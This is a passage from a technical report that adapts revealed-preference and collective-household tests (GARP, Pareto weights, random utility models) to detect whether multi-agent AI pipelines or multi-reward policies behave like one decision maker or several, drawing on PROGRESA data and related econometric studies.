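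### Whether the Mexican ratios agree

For their second factor, Attanasio and Lechene compare how many siblings the husband and wife each have in the same village, on the theory that someone with more relatives nearby has a stronger position at home. The evaluation survey covered every household in each village, and people in Mexico carry a surname from each parent, so they could usually work out who was related to whom. The variable runs from 0, when all the siblings belong to one spouse, to 1, when they all belong to the other.

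The table gives the effects on each food's share of the food budget, in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets. The ratios in the last column are calculated from these estimates.

| Food | Effect of PROGRESA | Effect of siblings | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starches | +3.5 (1.0) | −1.5 (0.5) | −2.3 |
| Fruit and vegetables | −1.7 (0.4) | +1.0 (0.25) | −1.7 |
| Meat, fish and dairy | −1.9 (0.8) | +0.9 (0.37) | −2.1 |

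For pulses and other foods, both effects are too close to zero to give a meaningful ratio. The three ratios in the table are similar, and given the standard errors they could easily be equal.

The formal test uses the equivalent condition. Attanasio and Lechene hold purchases of meat, fish and dairy fixed and test whether PROGRESA still affects the other foods. Its effect on starches falls from 3.5 points to 0.4, which they stress as a sign that the collective model explains the shift. But the standard error rises from 1.0 to 2.7, so the data are compatible with an effect as large as the original 3.5. The result doesn't contradict the collective model, but the test could have missed a fairly large departure from it.

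The negative ratios are also puzzling because they mean that the payment to mothers and the siblings variable pushed purchases in opposite directions. This makes sense if the variable measures the husband's share of the siblings, which is how the paper's formula defines it. But the paper also describes a version based on the siblings' wealth and defines it as the wife's share, even though the two versions have a correlation of 0.99. If the wife's share is correct, then the payment and the siblings variable had opposite effects on her influence, which would undermine the reason for using them. The proportionality test can't settle this because it doesn't depend on the sign of the ratio. For cases where the analyst knows in advance which member each factor favours, Bourguignon and colleagues suggest a stricter version, in which two factors that favour the same member must push purchases of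 every good in the same direction.

Later work on the programme makes the evidence less clear. De Rock, Potoms and Tommasi (2017) used the same two factors but found that households satisfied the collective model only in the 1998 data, six months after the programme began in the early villages. They rejected the model with data from 12 months after the first payment. Attanasio and Lechene had combined surveys from October 1998 and May 1999.

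### Constant weights hide the members

The demand formula also illustrates the earlier point that a group with fixed weights looks like a single agent. If m stays at 0.5, the taste shares in the formula are (0.35, 0.3, 0.35), whatever the prices and the budget. A single agent with those tastes would make the same purchases, and so would a different pair of members with equal weights and taste shares (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.2, 0.6). Nobody could distinguish these three systems by their purchases, however many price lists they used.

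The number of members makes no difference. With ten members and fixed weights, each taste share in the formula is a weighted average of ten numbers, which is still one number.

The same is true of a policy trained on ten rewards with fixed weights, if it always chooses the output with the highest total score from those within its budget. It passes the unitary test even if the rewards conflict on almost every decision, so passing doesn't show how many rewards the developers used or how much those rewards conflict.

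An experiment can also miss changes in the weights if it varies only the total budget. Bourguignon and colleagues consider a household whose weights depend on its budget but not on any distribution factor. If prices never change, its purchases look like those of one person whose tastes shift towards different goods as they get richer. An experimenter who gives a pipeline 50, 100 and 200 credits at the same prices therefore can't tell whether the planner is gaining influence or a single agent is responding normally to a larger budget.

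### What could make the weights of a trained policy vary

A policy trained with fixed weights may still behave as though the weights varied. One possible cause is that a reward model's scores are more spread out for some prompts than for others.

Stanczak, Meade and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*, describe the usual way of training a reward model. People compare pairs of outputs for the same prompt, and developers fit the scores r₁ and r₂ so that the probability of preferring the first output is

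exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)).

This probability depends only on the gap between the scores. If 73% of people prefer the first output, the gap is about 1, and if 95% prefer it, the gap is about 2.9. The reward model therefore produces larger gaps on subjects where people agree more, even if the choice matters no more there. When developers add this reward to another one with a fixed weight, it will have almost three times as much influence on subjects where 95% of people agree as on subjects where 73% do.

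Multiplying all the gaps in a reward by the same positive number doesn't change how it ranks outputs or lotteries over them, so this counts as a change in its weight but not its preferences. Suppose the planner and the reviewer in the earlier example are rewards with equal weights. If some prompts shrink the second reward's gaps to 3/7 of their usual size, the first reward's effective weight rises from 0.5 to 0.7, and the purchases move from (35,30,35) to (45,30,25). But a reward model may stretch some gaps and shrink others, or reverse them. Stanczak and colleagues point out that what counts as desirable often depends on the context. When a prompt changes the gaps unevenly or reverses them, it changes the member's preferences too, so the subject of the prompt is not a distribution factor.

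Training in stages could have a similar effect. Developers might train a policy to be helpful on a wide range of tasks and then train it to avoid harm on a narrower set. The second stage would probably have more influence on prompts that resemble its training prompts. The policy might then give more weight to checking when a task mentions medicine and to speed when it mentions spreadsheets, although the developers never chose different weights for the two kinds of task.

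Imperfect optimisation, such as bad choices at unfamiliar prices, is harder to interpret. Some of the policy's mistakes will look like changes in the weights. Other mistakes will make both rewards lower than they could have been, which no weights can explain.

All of these causes depend on the prompt. In a budget experiment, the prompts may differ only in three prices, so the effective weights of a single finished policy could be nearly constant. An experimenter who wants the weights to vary will usually have to change them deliberately.

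### Candidates in AI systems

To use something as a distribution factor, an experimenter has to show that it affects the balance of influence between members without changing what any member wants or which options fit the system's budget. The assessments below are proposals based on how these systems work, not experimental results.

| Candidate | Could it change preferences? | Could it change the budget? | Prospects |
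|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the credits | Only if agents read a hint into it | Not if the total is fixed | Good |
| Voting weights | Not if agents can't see them | No | Good |
| Speaking order | Yes, through what each agent reads | Slightly, if tokens cost credits | Fair |
| Orchestrator instructions | Yes, the orchestrator's own | Slightly, if tokens cost credits | Fair |
| Reward weights | Not those of the rewards | Yes, if they change output length | Good but expensive |
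| Merging coefficients | Possibly | Yes, if they change output length | Uncertain |
| Router biases | Probably | Possibly, through expert capacity | Poor |

Changing who holds the credits is the closest equivalent of the payment to mothers. The experimenter gives the planner 70 of the pipeline's 100 credits in some runs and 30 in others, and the reviewer holds the rest. Either agent can buy permits, which the whole pipeline uses. The agents have to negotiate over the purchase, because if each spends its own credits, the result may be two separate choices and not a compromise. They should also know that the split is random, because the planner might otherwise take a large account as a sign that the user wants more search.

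**Voting weights.** Ordinary code can collect each agent's score for every bundle within the budget, multiply the planner's scores by m and the reviewer's by 1 − m, and choose the bundle with the highest total. If the scores reflect what the agents want, m is the planner's Pareto weight. It can be hidden from the agents so that it doesn't affect their preferences or tempt them to exaggerate their scores.

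The voting rule has to allow for compromise. If two agents each vote for their favourite bundle and the agent with the larger weight wins, a weight of 0.51 has the same effect as 0.99. Averaging their favourite bundles works in the logarithmic example, where the planner alone would choose (60,30,10) and the reviewer alone would choose (10,30,60). With a weight of 0.7 on the planner, the average is (45,30,25), which is the efficient compromise. With other utility functions, the average may be inefficient.

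Doubling both voting weights is also a simple check. If only their ratio matters, the purchases must not change. Bourguignon and colleagues derive the same condition for a couple in which influence depends on the ratio of the partners' incomes, and report that they did not reject it in Canadian data.

Speaking order is easy to change and may affect influence, because the agent that speaks first may set the terms of the discussion. But changing the order also changes what each agent has read when it makes its proposal. A reviewer that has just read the planner's case for more search may want more search itself, which would be a change in preferences or information. To limit this, the experimenter can have both agents write their proposals separately and then vary only the order in which an orchestrator receives them.

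**Orchestrator instructions.** The instruction "when the agents disagree, give the reviewer's view twice as much weight" is about influence. "Favour the reviewer, because accuracy is essential" also specifies what the orchestrator should value. If the orchestrator is a member with preferences of its own, the second instruction changes those preferences as well as the balance between members. The first may do so too, since a language model could infer from it that the user cares about accuracy. As before, cases where the agents agree can reveal this, because an instruction that changes only influence should have no effect there.

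Changing the reward weights in training doesn't change each reward's score for a given output, because the rewards are separate from the policy. The analyst can verify this by scoring the same outputs again. Stanczak and colleagues note that combining different values into one reward is difficult, and list Pareto-optimal preference learning among the methods developers could use for it.

Stanczak and colleagues also describe how a reward for helpfulness can lead a model to write longer answers, because longer answers score better. If tokens cost credits, a policy with a higher weight on helpfulness may have a smaller budget left for everything else. Selling permits before the task starts avoids this, as long as the answer itself costs no credits.

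The main drawback is that every new weight requires another training run. Training involves random choices, so two runs with the same weight can produce different policies, and the experimenter needs several runs for each setting. Developers can instead train one policy to read the desired weights from its prompt. The experimenter can then change the weights without retraining, but the policy may have learned only a rough association between the numbers and certain styles of answer.

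With two rewards there is only one relative weight, so the test also needs a second factor, such as the amount of training on each reward or a merging coefficient.

**Merging coefficients.** To merge two models, developers combine the numbers that make up the two networks. They might train one copy of a model on the first reward and another on the second, and then use the network

θ = α·θ₁ + (1−α)·θ₂,

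where θ₁ and θ₂ are the two sets of network weights. At α = 1 this is the first model, and at α = 0 it is the second. Changing α requires no further training.

The formula resembles the weighted sum in the collective model, but it averages the networks' parameters rather than their utilities. A network's output isn't a linear function of its parameters, so the merged model needn't maximise any weighted sum of the two rewards. At α = 0.5 it might be a good compromise, or it might have lost some of the abilities of both models.

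The proportionality test can help show whether merging policies has the same effect as changing the reward weight. Suppose a policy trained on both rewards together buys 45 units of search, 30 code runs and 25 checks when the first reward has a weight of 0.7. The experimenter adjusts α until the merged model also buys 45 units of search. If it then buys 30 code runs and 25 checks, merging had the same effect as changing the weight. If it buys 20 code runs and 35 checks, α has changed something besides the balance between the rewards, or one of the policies is inefficient.

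In a mixture-of-experts model, developers can add a constant, called a router bias, to the router's score for an expert so that the expert receives more tokens. But experts mostly do narrow jobs in writing text, so there is little reason to treat them as household members with preferences. A bias therefore changes which computations the model performs, much like editing one person's brain. It may also push an expert past its capacity, so that some tokens skip it. Router biases would make sense as distribution factors only if the experimenter had already found groups of experts with stable and different preferences.

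For agents, the transcript replay described earlier serves the same purpose as the single-mother check if the experimenter repeats it at each setting of the factor. If the planner, deciding alone, buys (60,30,10) whether it believes it speaks first or last, the speaking order has not changed its preferences over these goods. Hidden voting weights pass this check automatically because changing them does not change what the agent reads.

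### What random assignment adds

Economists studying households usually cannot set distribution factors themselves. Even in Mexico, only one of the two factors was assigned at random. The other involved the couple's siblings, so Attanasio and Lechene had to argue that relatives affect a couple's balance of power but not its tastes in food. A 2009 study by Bobonis used the same programme with rainfall as the second factor, and they criticise it for not explaining why rain would affect the balance of power.

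*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* similarly contrasts econometricians, who mostly work with data in which choices are related to causes they can't observe, with reinforcement learning researchers, who usually control the process that generates their data. An experimenter testing a pipeline has the same control and can assign both factors at random.

Suppose a pipeline's operator gives the reviewer more voting weight on difficult tasks. Those tasks also need more checks, so the reviewer's weight and the number of checks will rise together in the pipeline's logs, even if the weight has no effect. If the operator instead sets the weight at random for each task, difficult tasks are as likely as easy ones to get a high weight, and the difference in the average number of checks purchased between high-weight and low-weight tasks measures the effect of the weight.

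The experimenter can also clear the system's memory and repeat the same task with the same prices and budget, changing only the distribution factor. Economists can't do this with a family. Attanasio and Lechene had to estimate how food purchases depend on total food spending, because the payment raised both income and the mother's share of it. With an AI system, the experimenter can keep the budget fixed at 100 credits.

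Random assignment does not make a variable a distribution factor. If the experimenter tosses a coin to decide whether to tell the reviewer that accuracy is essential, the message's effect can't be confused with the effect of task difficulty, but the message still changes the reviewer's preferences. According to Attanasio and Lechene, treating a variable as a distribution factor rather than an influence on tastes is an untestable assumption. For AI agents it is partly testable, because the experimenter can observe each agent alone at every setting of the variable.

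An experimenter who controls both factors can also combine them. In the example above, the first factor alone led to (45,30,25) and the second alone to (40,30,30). With both switched on, the planner's weight might be 0.8, which gives (50,30,20), or it might be lower if the two factors partly overlap. The collective model doesn't determine how they combine, but with these tastes every possible weight gives 30 code runs and a total of 70 units of search and checks. A result of (42,30,28) would therefore fit the model, but (50,20,30) would not.

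## Random outputs: noise, alternation and compromise

Real pipelines often buy different bundles at the same prices, budget and distribution factors, even when the experimenter clears the memory between requests. The examples so far assumed that this doesn't happen. It complicates the tests described so far, because a record with one purchase per price list depends partly on chance. But the variation can also help distinguish several members from one, because members who take turns produce a different spread of purchases from a single member who makes mistakes.

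### Where the variation comes from

| Source | Why the purchase can change | How to hold it fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Token sampling | The model draws each token at random from its probabilities | Set the temperature to zero |
| Batch effects | Other requests on the same hardware change how numbers round | Run the model alone, with a fixed batch size |
| Expert routing | Rounding changes which experts the router selects, or an expert is full | The same, with no limit on expert capacity |
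| Tool responses | A search returns different pages on different days | Save the responses and replay them |
| Message order | Agents working in parallel finish in a different order | Deliver their messages in a set order |

The *temperature* setting controls how randomly the model chooses each token. At zero, the model always chooses the most probable token, but this removes only the first source of variation in the table.

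Batch effects arise because computers round numbers. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it starts with 1.00, each small number disappears in the rounding and the total is 1.00. If it adds the small numbers first, the total is 1.01. The number of requests in a batch can change the order of such additions inside a language model. The differences are tiny and matter mainly when two tokens are almost equally probable, or when two experts have almost the same router score. But once one token differs, the rest of the answer may change too, because the model continues from different text.

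How much a system's answers vary at temperature zero depends on the model, the hardware and the prompt. An experimenter should measure this variation for the system being tested by sending it the same price list perhaps 30 times before the main test.

### Three explanations with the same average

Suppose a system has 100 to spend at prices (2,1), and its purchases vary but average (25,50). This could be **noise**, where the system always intends to buy (25,50) but sometimes misses. It could be **alternation**, where one member decides each purchase, but not always the same member. Or it could be **compromise** with varying weights, where every purchase reflects both members' preferences, but the weight on each member changes between purchases.

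To compare these, take two members with logarithmic utilities, as in the earlier demand formula, who both care about the total purchase. The first member has taste shares (0.9,0.1) and the second (0.1,0.9). Deciding alone, the first member would spend 90 on the first good and buy (45,10), while the second would buy (5,90).

| Explanation | Purchases at prices (2,1) | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Scattered around (25,50) | (25,50) |
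| Alternation, each member deciding half the time | (45,10) or (5,90) | (25,50) |
| Compromise, with the first member's weight equally often 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 | (15,70), (25,50) or (35,30) | (25,50) |

If the two members alternate, their average purchases equal what they would buy if they compromised with equal weights every time. This holds at any prices, because with these utilities averaging the members' purchases gives the same result as averaging their taste shares. An analyst who sees only averages can't distinguish the three explanations.

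The full distribution of purchases can distinguish these three explanations. Noise puts most purchases near the middle, alternation leaves the middle empty, and varying weights spread purchases between the two extremes.

The difference also matters to the members. If each judges a lottery by its expected utility, both would rather have (25,50) for certain than toss a coin between (45,10) and (5,90). Each values the coin toss only as much as a certain purchase of (15,30), which costs 60. Alternation therefore wastes the equivalent of 40% of the budget, even though each purchase is the best possible one for one of the members.

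The shape of the distribution isn't proof, however. If the members' weights jump between nearly 0 and nearly 1, a compromise looks just like alternation. A single agent that reads an ambiguous instruction in two ways would also produce two clusters. Two clusters are a reason to look for two members in the logs, which may record which agent made each purchase. If they do, the experimenter can apply GARP to each agent's purchases separately.

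### Two consistent members, one inconsistent record

Alternation can also make single draws from consistent members violate GARP. At prices (1,2), the first member would buy (90,5) and the second (10,45). Each member's purchases at the two price lists are consistent. But if the first member decides at prices (2,1) and the second at prices (1,2), the record is (45,10) and (10,45), which is this report's first example of a GARP violation. If a fair coin toss picks the member each time, this happens in one record out of four. If the experimenter pools ten draws at each price list, the chance of at least one violation is above 99%.

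The averages, (25,50) and (50,25), satisfy GARP. So averaging the draws before testing can make two alternating members look like one consistent agent, while pooling the draws makes the members look incoherent.

Two consistent members can together look even less coherent than random choice. Suppose a program picks a point on each budget line at random, with every point equally likely. Its purchase at prices (2,1) is affordable at prices (1,2) one time in three, and its purchase at (1,2) is affordable at (2,1) equally often. Both are true in one record out of nine, and those records violate GARP. The two consistent members violate GARP in one record out of four.

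### The random utility test

A better approach is to test the frequencies of different purchases directly. In a random utility model, each choice maximises a utility function drawn from a fixed probability distribution. Alternation between two utility functions with fixed probabilities is a simple case. McFadden and Richter worked out which choice frequencies such models can produce, and Kitamura and Stoye (2018), in *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models*, turned the idea into a statistical test for budget data.

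**Dividing budgets into patches.** The test first cuts each budget line wherever another crosses it. The two lines in the example cross at about (33,33). On the line for prices (2,1), purchases with more than 33 units of the first good would have cost less than 100 at prices (1,2), and purchases with fewer would have cost more. These two stretches are called patches. The exact purchase within a patch doesn't matter, because every point in it reveals the same preferences.

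A pattern is a choice of one patch from each budget. With two budgets of two patches each, there are four patterns. Only one violates GARP, because each purchase in it would have been affordable at the other budget's prices. The other three are consistent with GARP and go into the test.

**Looking for a mixture.** The analyst then asks whether some mixture of the consistent patterns reproduces the observed frequencies. With π for the list of frequencies, A for a table with one column per consistent pattern, and ν for the share of each pattern in the mixture, the condition is

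π = Aν, with every entry of ν at least zero.

In the two-budget example, let f₁ be the share of purchases at the first prices that would have been affordable at the second, and let f₂ be the share of purchases at the second prices that would have been affordable at the first. Each consistent pattern contains at most one such purchase, so no mixture of these patterns can have f₁ + f₂ greater than 1.

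Alternation passes the test because if the first member decides with probability r at both price lists, then f₁ = r and f₂ = 1 − r, which sum to exactly 1 for any r.

The procedure is the same with more goods and more budgets, but the list of patterns gets longer. In the earlier pipeline design, the pipeline has 60 credits and faces three price lists, each making a different resource four times as expensive as the others. Every budget has four patches, which differ in whether the pipeline bought more of the expensive resource than of each cheap one. Taking one patch from each budget gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 patterns, of which 25 are consistent.

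**Allowing for chance.** Observed frequencies come from a limited number of draws, so they may miss the condition slightly even when the model is true. Kitamura and Stoye measure the distance with

J = N · min (π̂ − Aν)′Ω(π̂ − Aν),

where π̂ is the list of observed frequencies, N is the total number of draws, Ω is a set of weights for the different patches, and the minimum is over all permitted mixtures ν. If the observed frequencies fit some mixture exactly, J is zero.

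Random resamples of the data show how large J could get by chance, as in Hubner's comparison of couples with single people, which follows this method. The resamples must treat the model as true, so Kitamura and Stoye centre them on the nearest permitted mixture instead of the observed frequencies. They also require that mixture to give every consistent pattern a small positive share. This adjustment controls the rate of false rejections when the true frequencies lie at or near the edge of what the model allows. Fixed alternation is at that edge in the two-budget example, so the adjustment would matter for a pipeline.

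When Kitamura and Stoye applied the test to British household spending, the estimated frequencies did not fit any mixture exactly, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

### A router that responds to prices

The model requires the distribution of utility functions to be the same at every price list. A router whose choice of member depends on prices breaks this requirement.

Suppose a router sends 80% of decisions to the first member at prices (2,1) and 80% to the second member at prices (1,2), perhaps because it sends each decision to the agent that knows most about the expensive good. Then f₁ and f₂ are both 0.8 and sum to 1.6, so the random utility model fails. With 100 draws at each price list and equal weights on all patches, J is 200 × 0.36 = 72.

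A failure of the random utility test doesn't rule out two efficient members, because the collective model allows prices to shift the members' influence. It is evidence against the simpler idea that the mixture of tastes is the same at every price.

The test can't detect every such router. If the router instead favours the member whose preferred good is cheap, f₁ and f₂ are both 0.2. Their sum is 0.4, and the frequencies pass the test because a fixed mixture of tastes could also have produced them.

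A group that compromises with randomly varying weights also passes the random utility test, provided the weights have the same distribution at every price list. For any given weight, the group acts like a single agent with blended tastes, so drawing a weight amounts to drawing one of these agents. The test therefore does little to distinguish alternation from compromise. To tell them apart, an analyst needs the shape of the distribution or the logs.

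### What a pass can conceal

Even the program that picks points at random passes, since its f₁ and f₂ are each one third. Im and Rehbeck (2021), in *Non-rationalizable Individuals, Stochastic Rationalizability, and Sampling*, study this weakness using the same prices, (2,1) and (1,2). In one of their examples, 10% of people make contradictory choices and the other 90% never choose a point that was affordable at the other prices. The combined frequencies pass because a population with no contradictory people could produce the same ones. They show that a population can pass with up to half its members inconsistent.

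Im and Rehbeck find that a larger sample can make it harder to detect the inconsistent people. When the true frequencies pass the test, a small sample may still fail it by chance, but this becomes less likely as the sample grows.

They also distinguish between observing different people at each price list and following the same people across both. An experimenter who starts a new conversation for every price list is in the first situation, since nothing connects a run at one price list with a run at another. But a pipeline may draw something once, such as which agent leads, and keep it for a whole session. The experimenter can then test whether each session's purchases satisfy GARP before combining any frequencies, which would discard the link between runs.

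### One random chooser or several fixed ones

A similar ambiguity arises when a system chooses between two options. If it chooses A over B in 60% of runs, the last step may be a weighted coin toss in every run, or something earlier, such as which agent spoke first, may have settled the choice for A in 60% of runs and for B in the rest. In *Is Complexity the Problem?*, Si (2026) makes the same point about people. A 60% share could mean that everyone chooses A with probability 0.6, or that 60% of people always choose A and the rest never do.

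Choices among three options can sometimes distinguish a mixture of fixed rankings from a single noisy chooser. Suppose a system chooses A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time. If each run follows its own fixed ranking, at least 80% of runs must rank A above B and B above C, so the system must choose A over C at least 80% of the time. If it does so only 60% of the time, no mixture of fixed rankings can explain the results, but a single chooser who finds A and C hard to compare could.

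Consistent rankings can also combine into inconsistent majorities. Three equally common rankings (A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B) produce majorities for A over B, B over C, and C over A. Each ranking is consistent, but a single agent with those majorities would have circular preferences. In Si's tests on two existing experiments, one about snacks and one about how similar images look, differences between people explained the results better than difficult comparisons did.

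An experimenter can go further than Si could, because a pipeline can be replayed from the middle. The experimenter could save 20 transcripts that stop just before the final choice and run the last step 20 times from each. If the randomness comes from the last step, each transcript will lead to A in about 60% of replays, give or take 11 percentage points. If an earlier event determines the choice, some transcripts will lead to A almost every time and others almost never. The experimenter can then read the two groups of transcripts and look for what differs.

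### Treating the variation as error

Economists have a different method for cases where the buyer may be consistent but the recorded choices are inaccurate. Aguiar and Kashaev (2020), in *Stochastic Revealed Preferences with Measurement Error*, distinguish between the true purchase, q*, and the recorded one, q, which differ by an error w. They apply Afriat's inequalities to the true purchases:

U_s − U_k ≤ λ_k p_k·(q*_s − q*_k), where q* = q − w.

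Nobody observes w, so the test checks whether any distribution of errors would make the inequalities hold. Without a restriction on the errors, one always exists, because large enough errors can explain any contradiction. Aguiar and Kashaev therefore require a *centring condition*, such as that the errors average zero. They don't need to know anything else about the distribution. Each buyer can have any preferences, as long as they stay the same throughout.

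Whether the test rejects utility maximisation depends on where the errors are assumed to occur. In data from a widely used budget experiment, most people failed the ordinary GARP test. Aguiar and Kashaev still rejected utility maximisation when they assumed that people knew what they wanted but made mistakes entering it. They could not reject it when they assumed that people misread the prices, with errors that averaged out. The distinction is useful for language models, which may also misread prices. But if a model consistently mistakes a high price for a good deal, as GPT may have done when Chen and colleagues reversed the wording, its errors go in one direction and don't average out as the centring condition requires.

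Alternating members meet the condition too easily. At prices (2,1), an analyst could treat (25,50) as the true purchase and explain the observed purchases (45,10) and (5,90) by errors of (+20,−40) and (−20,+40). The errors average zero and the supposed true purchases satisfy GARP, so the test would accept a single decision maker. To prevent this, the analyst has to limit the size of the errors. The variation in one agent's purchases when it works alone with the same settings would be a reasonable guide.

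Aguiar and Kashaev also use a Spanish survey to compare single people with couples. They test exponential discounting, in which each extra period of delay reduces the value of consumption by the same proportion. They cannot reject it for single people but do reject it for couples, and suggest that combining two people's preferences causes the inconsistency.

A couple can be inconsistent over time even when each partner is consistent. Suppose one partner values each later year at 0.9 of the year before, and the other at 0.5. With equal weights, the couple's average values for the next three years are 0.7, 0.53 and 0.427. The first year of delay reduces the value by 30%, but the third reduces it by about 19%. Aguiar and Kashaev show that their method extends to a collective model of the household. A similar experiment could have a pipeline divide credits between tasks now and tasks later, if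 its agents discount delayed tasks at different rates.

### Letting the weights be random

Neither of these methods tries to recover the members' weights. Hubner (2023), in *Identification of unobserved distribution factors and preferences in the collective household model*, lets preferences and Pareto weights vary between households for reasons the economist can't see. Hubner shows that an economist can still recover each member's preferences and weight from the distribution of choices, without assuming a formula for the utility functions, and applies the method to the working hours of couples with children in the Netherlands.

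This requires more detailed data, because the economist must observe what each member consumed privately. The model must also be *invertible*, meaning that different combinations of preferences and weights always produce different observed choices.

Totals alone don't meet this requirement. At prices (2,1) and with equal weights, taste shares of (0.9,0.1) and (0.1,0.9) give the same total, (25,50), as taste shares of (0.7,0.3) and (0.3,0.7). Now suppose the goods are private and, according to the logs, the first member consumed (27,6) and the second (2,36). The first member's part cost 60 and the second's cost 40, so with logarithmic utilities their weights are 0.6 and 0.4. Each member's tastes can be calculated from how it divided its spending between the two goods.

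The approach is most promising for a pipeline when the agents have separate tasks and researchers can use the logs to assign most of the goods to particular agents. It won't work for rewards that all score the same output.

### What language models add

Economists rarely see the same person make the same choice hundreds of times, but they can have a language model do so. If the model's weights are published, they can sometimes read the probabilities without sampling.

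*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* explains why these probabilities fit the random utility framework so well. Before choosing a token, a model gives each candidate i a score u_i, called a logit. With temperature τ, the probability of choosing i is

exp(u_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(u_j/τ).

This is exactly the probability that the model picks i if it adds an independent random shock, scaled by τ, to each score and chooses the highest total. The shocks have to follow the Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like curve. In human studies, economists have to estimate the scores from choices, but here they can read them directly.

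The formula guarantees a random utility model within one prompt, but it doesn't guarantee that the scores stay the same across prompts. The study tested this on 12 models that chose between investments by naming a letter, without reasoning first. All 12 preferred investments with higher returns and lower risk, and their rankings were mostly free of cycles. But adding a clearly worse third option often changed the odds between the first two. On a scale where 1 means no change, the models scored between 0.12 and 0.92. A score of 0.12 means the odds changed by a factor of about 15.

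Most of the models also chose one label far more often than the other when both options were identical. This could badly mislead a test for several members, because if an experimenter shuffles the order of two nearly equal bundles, a model that always picks option A will choose each bundle half the time and appear to alternate.

The study solves this by presenting every pair in both orders and taking half the difference between the two gaps in score. Suppose option A scores 3 points more than option B when A is the first bundle, but only 1 point more when A is the second bundle. Then the first bundle is worth ½(3 − 1) = 1 point more than the second, and being option A is worth 2 points.

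Changing the temperature is another way to check where the randomness comes from. Suppose a model chooses between two labels 60% to 40% at temperature 1. If the final token is the only source of randomness, the formula implies a split of 69% to 31% at 0.5 and 98% to 2% at 0.1. If the split hardly changes when the final step's temperature is lowered, something earlier in the pipeline probably determines the choice.

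The analyst can't always read the probability of a purchase directly from the model's scores. A bundle such as (45,10) takes several tokens, so the analyst has to multiply the probability of each token given the ones before it. If the model reasons before answering, or several agents exchange messages, the probability depends on all the reasoning or conversations that could have led to the purchase, and the only practical option is to estimate it by sampling.

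A different kind of test needs only one answer per menu. In *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, Seror presented 39 models with 161 rounds of questions about moral dilemmas, each with a menu of 100 permitted answers. He did not require perfect consistency, because the limited menus could force even a consistent model into contradictions. Instead, he compared each model's consistency score with the scores of artificial datasets made of random choices from the same menus. A model passed at the 5% level if it scored higher than 95% of these datasets.

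Seven of the 39 models passed. If all of them had chosen at random, about two would have passed, so the result shows some consistency, though one or two of the seven may have passed by luck. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the number is of limited interest now.

Seror's test takes random choice as its null hypothesis and looks for evidence that the model chooses more consistently than that, whereas Kitamura and Stoye's test takes consistency as the null. A model that fails Seror's test may still have stable preferences that the menus couldn't reveal. A failure could also come from several members with clear preferences, because two consistent members who alternate can violate GARP more often than random choice does.

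### How many draws to take

The number of draws needed depends on how large a violation the experimenter wants to detect. The table applies to the two-budget condition, f₁ + f₂ ≤ 1, when both frequencies are near one half. The last column shows how far the true sum must exceed 1 for a simple test at the 5% level to detect the violation 80% of the time.

| Draws per price list | Standard error of each frequency | Detectable excess over 1 |
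|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| 400 | 0.025 | 0.09 |

About 100 draws per price list seems a sensible starting point, though 400 would be better for subtler effects. With 100 draws, the experimenter can easily detect the router with a sum of 1.6. If none of the 100 purchases falls between two clusters, the experimenter can also be about 95% confident that fewer than 3% of purchases fall there. These numbers assume independent draws, so each draw needs a new conversation. Twenty replays of one transcript don't count as 20 draws from the whole pipeline.

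The experimenter should keep the model version, wording, temperature and tools the same across all price lists, and mix the lists in random order so that a change in the provider's hardware doesn't affect only one of them. The system should first be run as people would use it, with its usual randomness. The experimenter can then fix one source of randomness from the first table at a time and see how much of the variation disappears. For example, if fixing the message order turns two clusters into one, the order determined which agent's preferences prevailed.

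The experimenter should publish every draw, with its price list, its option order and the agent that made the final decision, as well as the number of invalid answers. With only the averages, other researchers could not check whether the system was compromising or taking turns.

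## Computing the test and judging its power

An analyst who has a record of prices and total purchases can test it for one decision maker and then for two, in four steps:

1. Work out what every bundle would have cost at every set of prices, and mark the bundles that the system could have afforded on each occasion. For T observations, this table has T² entries.
2. Check GARP. If the record passes, stop, because it also fits any number of members who share one utility function.
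3. Set aside the observations that play no part in any GARP violation.
4. Search the rest for preferences that two efficient members could have had.

If the analyst also knows who consumed some of the goods, the shortcuts in the second and third steps are no longer reliable, because total purchases can satisfy GARP even when the data rule out two members.

### Why GARP is quick to check

GARP forbids contradictory chains of any length, but the analyst doesn't have to list the chains. The usual method, Warshall's algorithm, takes each observation u in turn as a possible link between two others. If the system prefers s to u and u to t, the algorithm marks s as preferred to t. With T observations, there are T possible links and T² pairs to check for each, so the algorithm takes about T³ steps. For 50 price lists that is 125,000 steps, which a laptop finishes almost instantly. Talla Nobibon,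 Smeulders and Spieksma, in *A Note on Testing Axioms of Revealed Preference*, present a faster algorithm whose running time grows only with T².

### Searching for two sets of preferences

If an efficient pair bought bundle s when it could have afforded t, at least one member must prefer s to t. The analyst doesn't know whether that is the first member, the second, or both. Cherchye, De Rock and Vermeulen (2009), in *Opening the Black Box of Intrahousehold Decision Making*, put the number of combinations of these three possibilities at up to 3^(T²) for T observations, which is about 3 × 10³⁰ when T is only eight.

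For each combination, the analyst fills in the preferences that chains imply and then checks two conditions. If both members prefer s to t, then s must have cost at least as much as t when the group bought t. If one member prefers r to t and the other prefers s to t, then r and s together must have cost at least as much as t at that time. Otherwise the group could have made both members better off. The analyst also uses two further rules, based on the same reasoning, to deduce one member's preference from the other's.

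The earlier record in which a pipeline buys 12 units of the expensive resource and 6 of each cheap one is small enough to search by hand. Each bundle was affordable on both of the other occasions, which gives six comparisons and 3⁶ = 729 combinations. Either alternative would have cost only 42 of the 60 credits, so the members can't both prefer it to the bundle bought. They must therefore rank the three bundles in opposite orders, which leaves six combinations. In each, one member prefers one alternative to the middle bundle and the other member prefers the second alternative. The two alternatives together would have cost 84 credits, more than the 60 spent, so all six combinations pass. If the pipeline buys 14 units of the expensive resource and 2 of each cheap one instead, the two alternatives would have cost 48 credits together, and all six combinations fail.

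Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues (2008), in *Nonparametric tests of collectively rational consumption behavior*, write this search as an integer program, a set of inequalities whose unknowns must be whole numbers. The unknown x¹_st is 1 if the first member prefers s to t and 0 if not, and x²_st does the same for the second member. Whenever t was affordable on occasion s, the program requires

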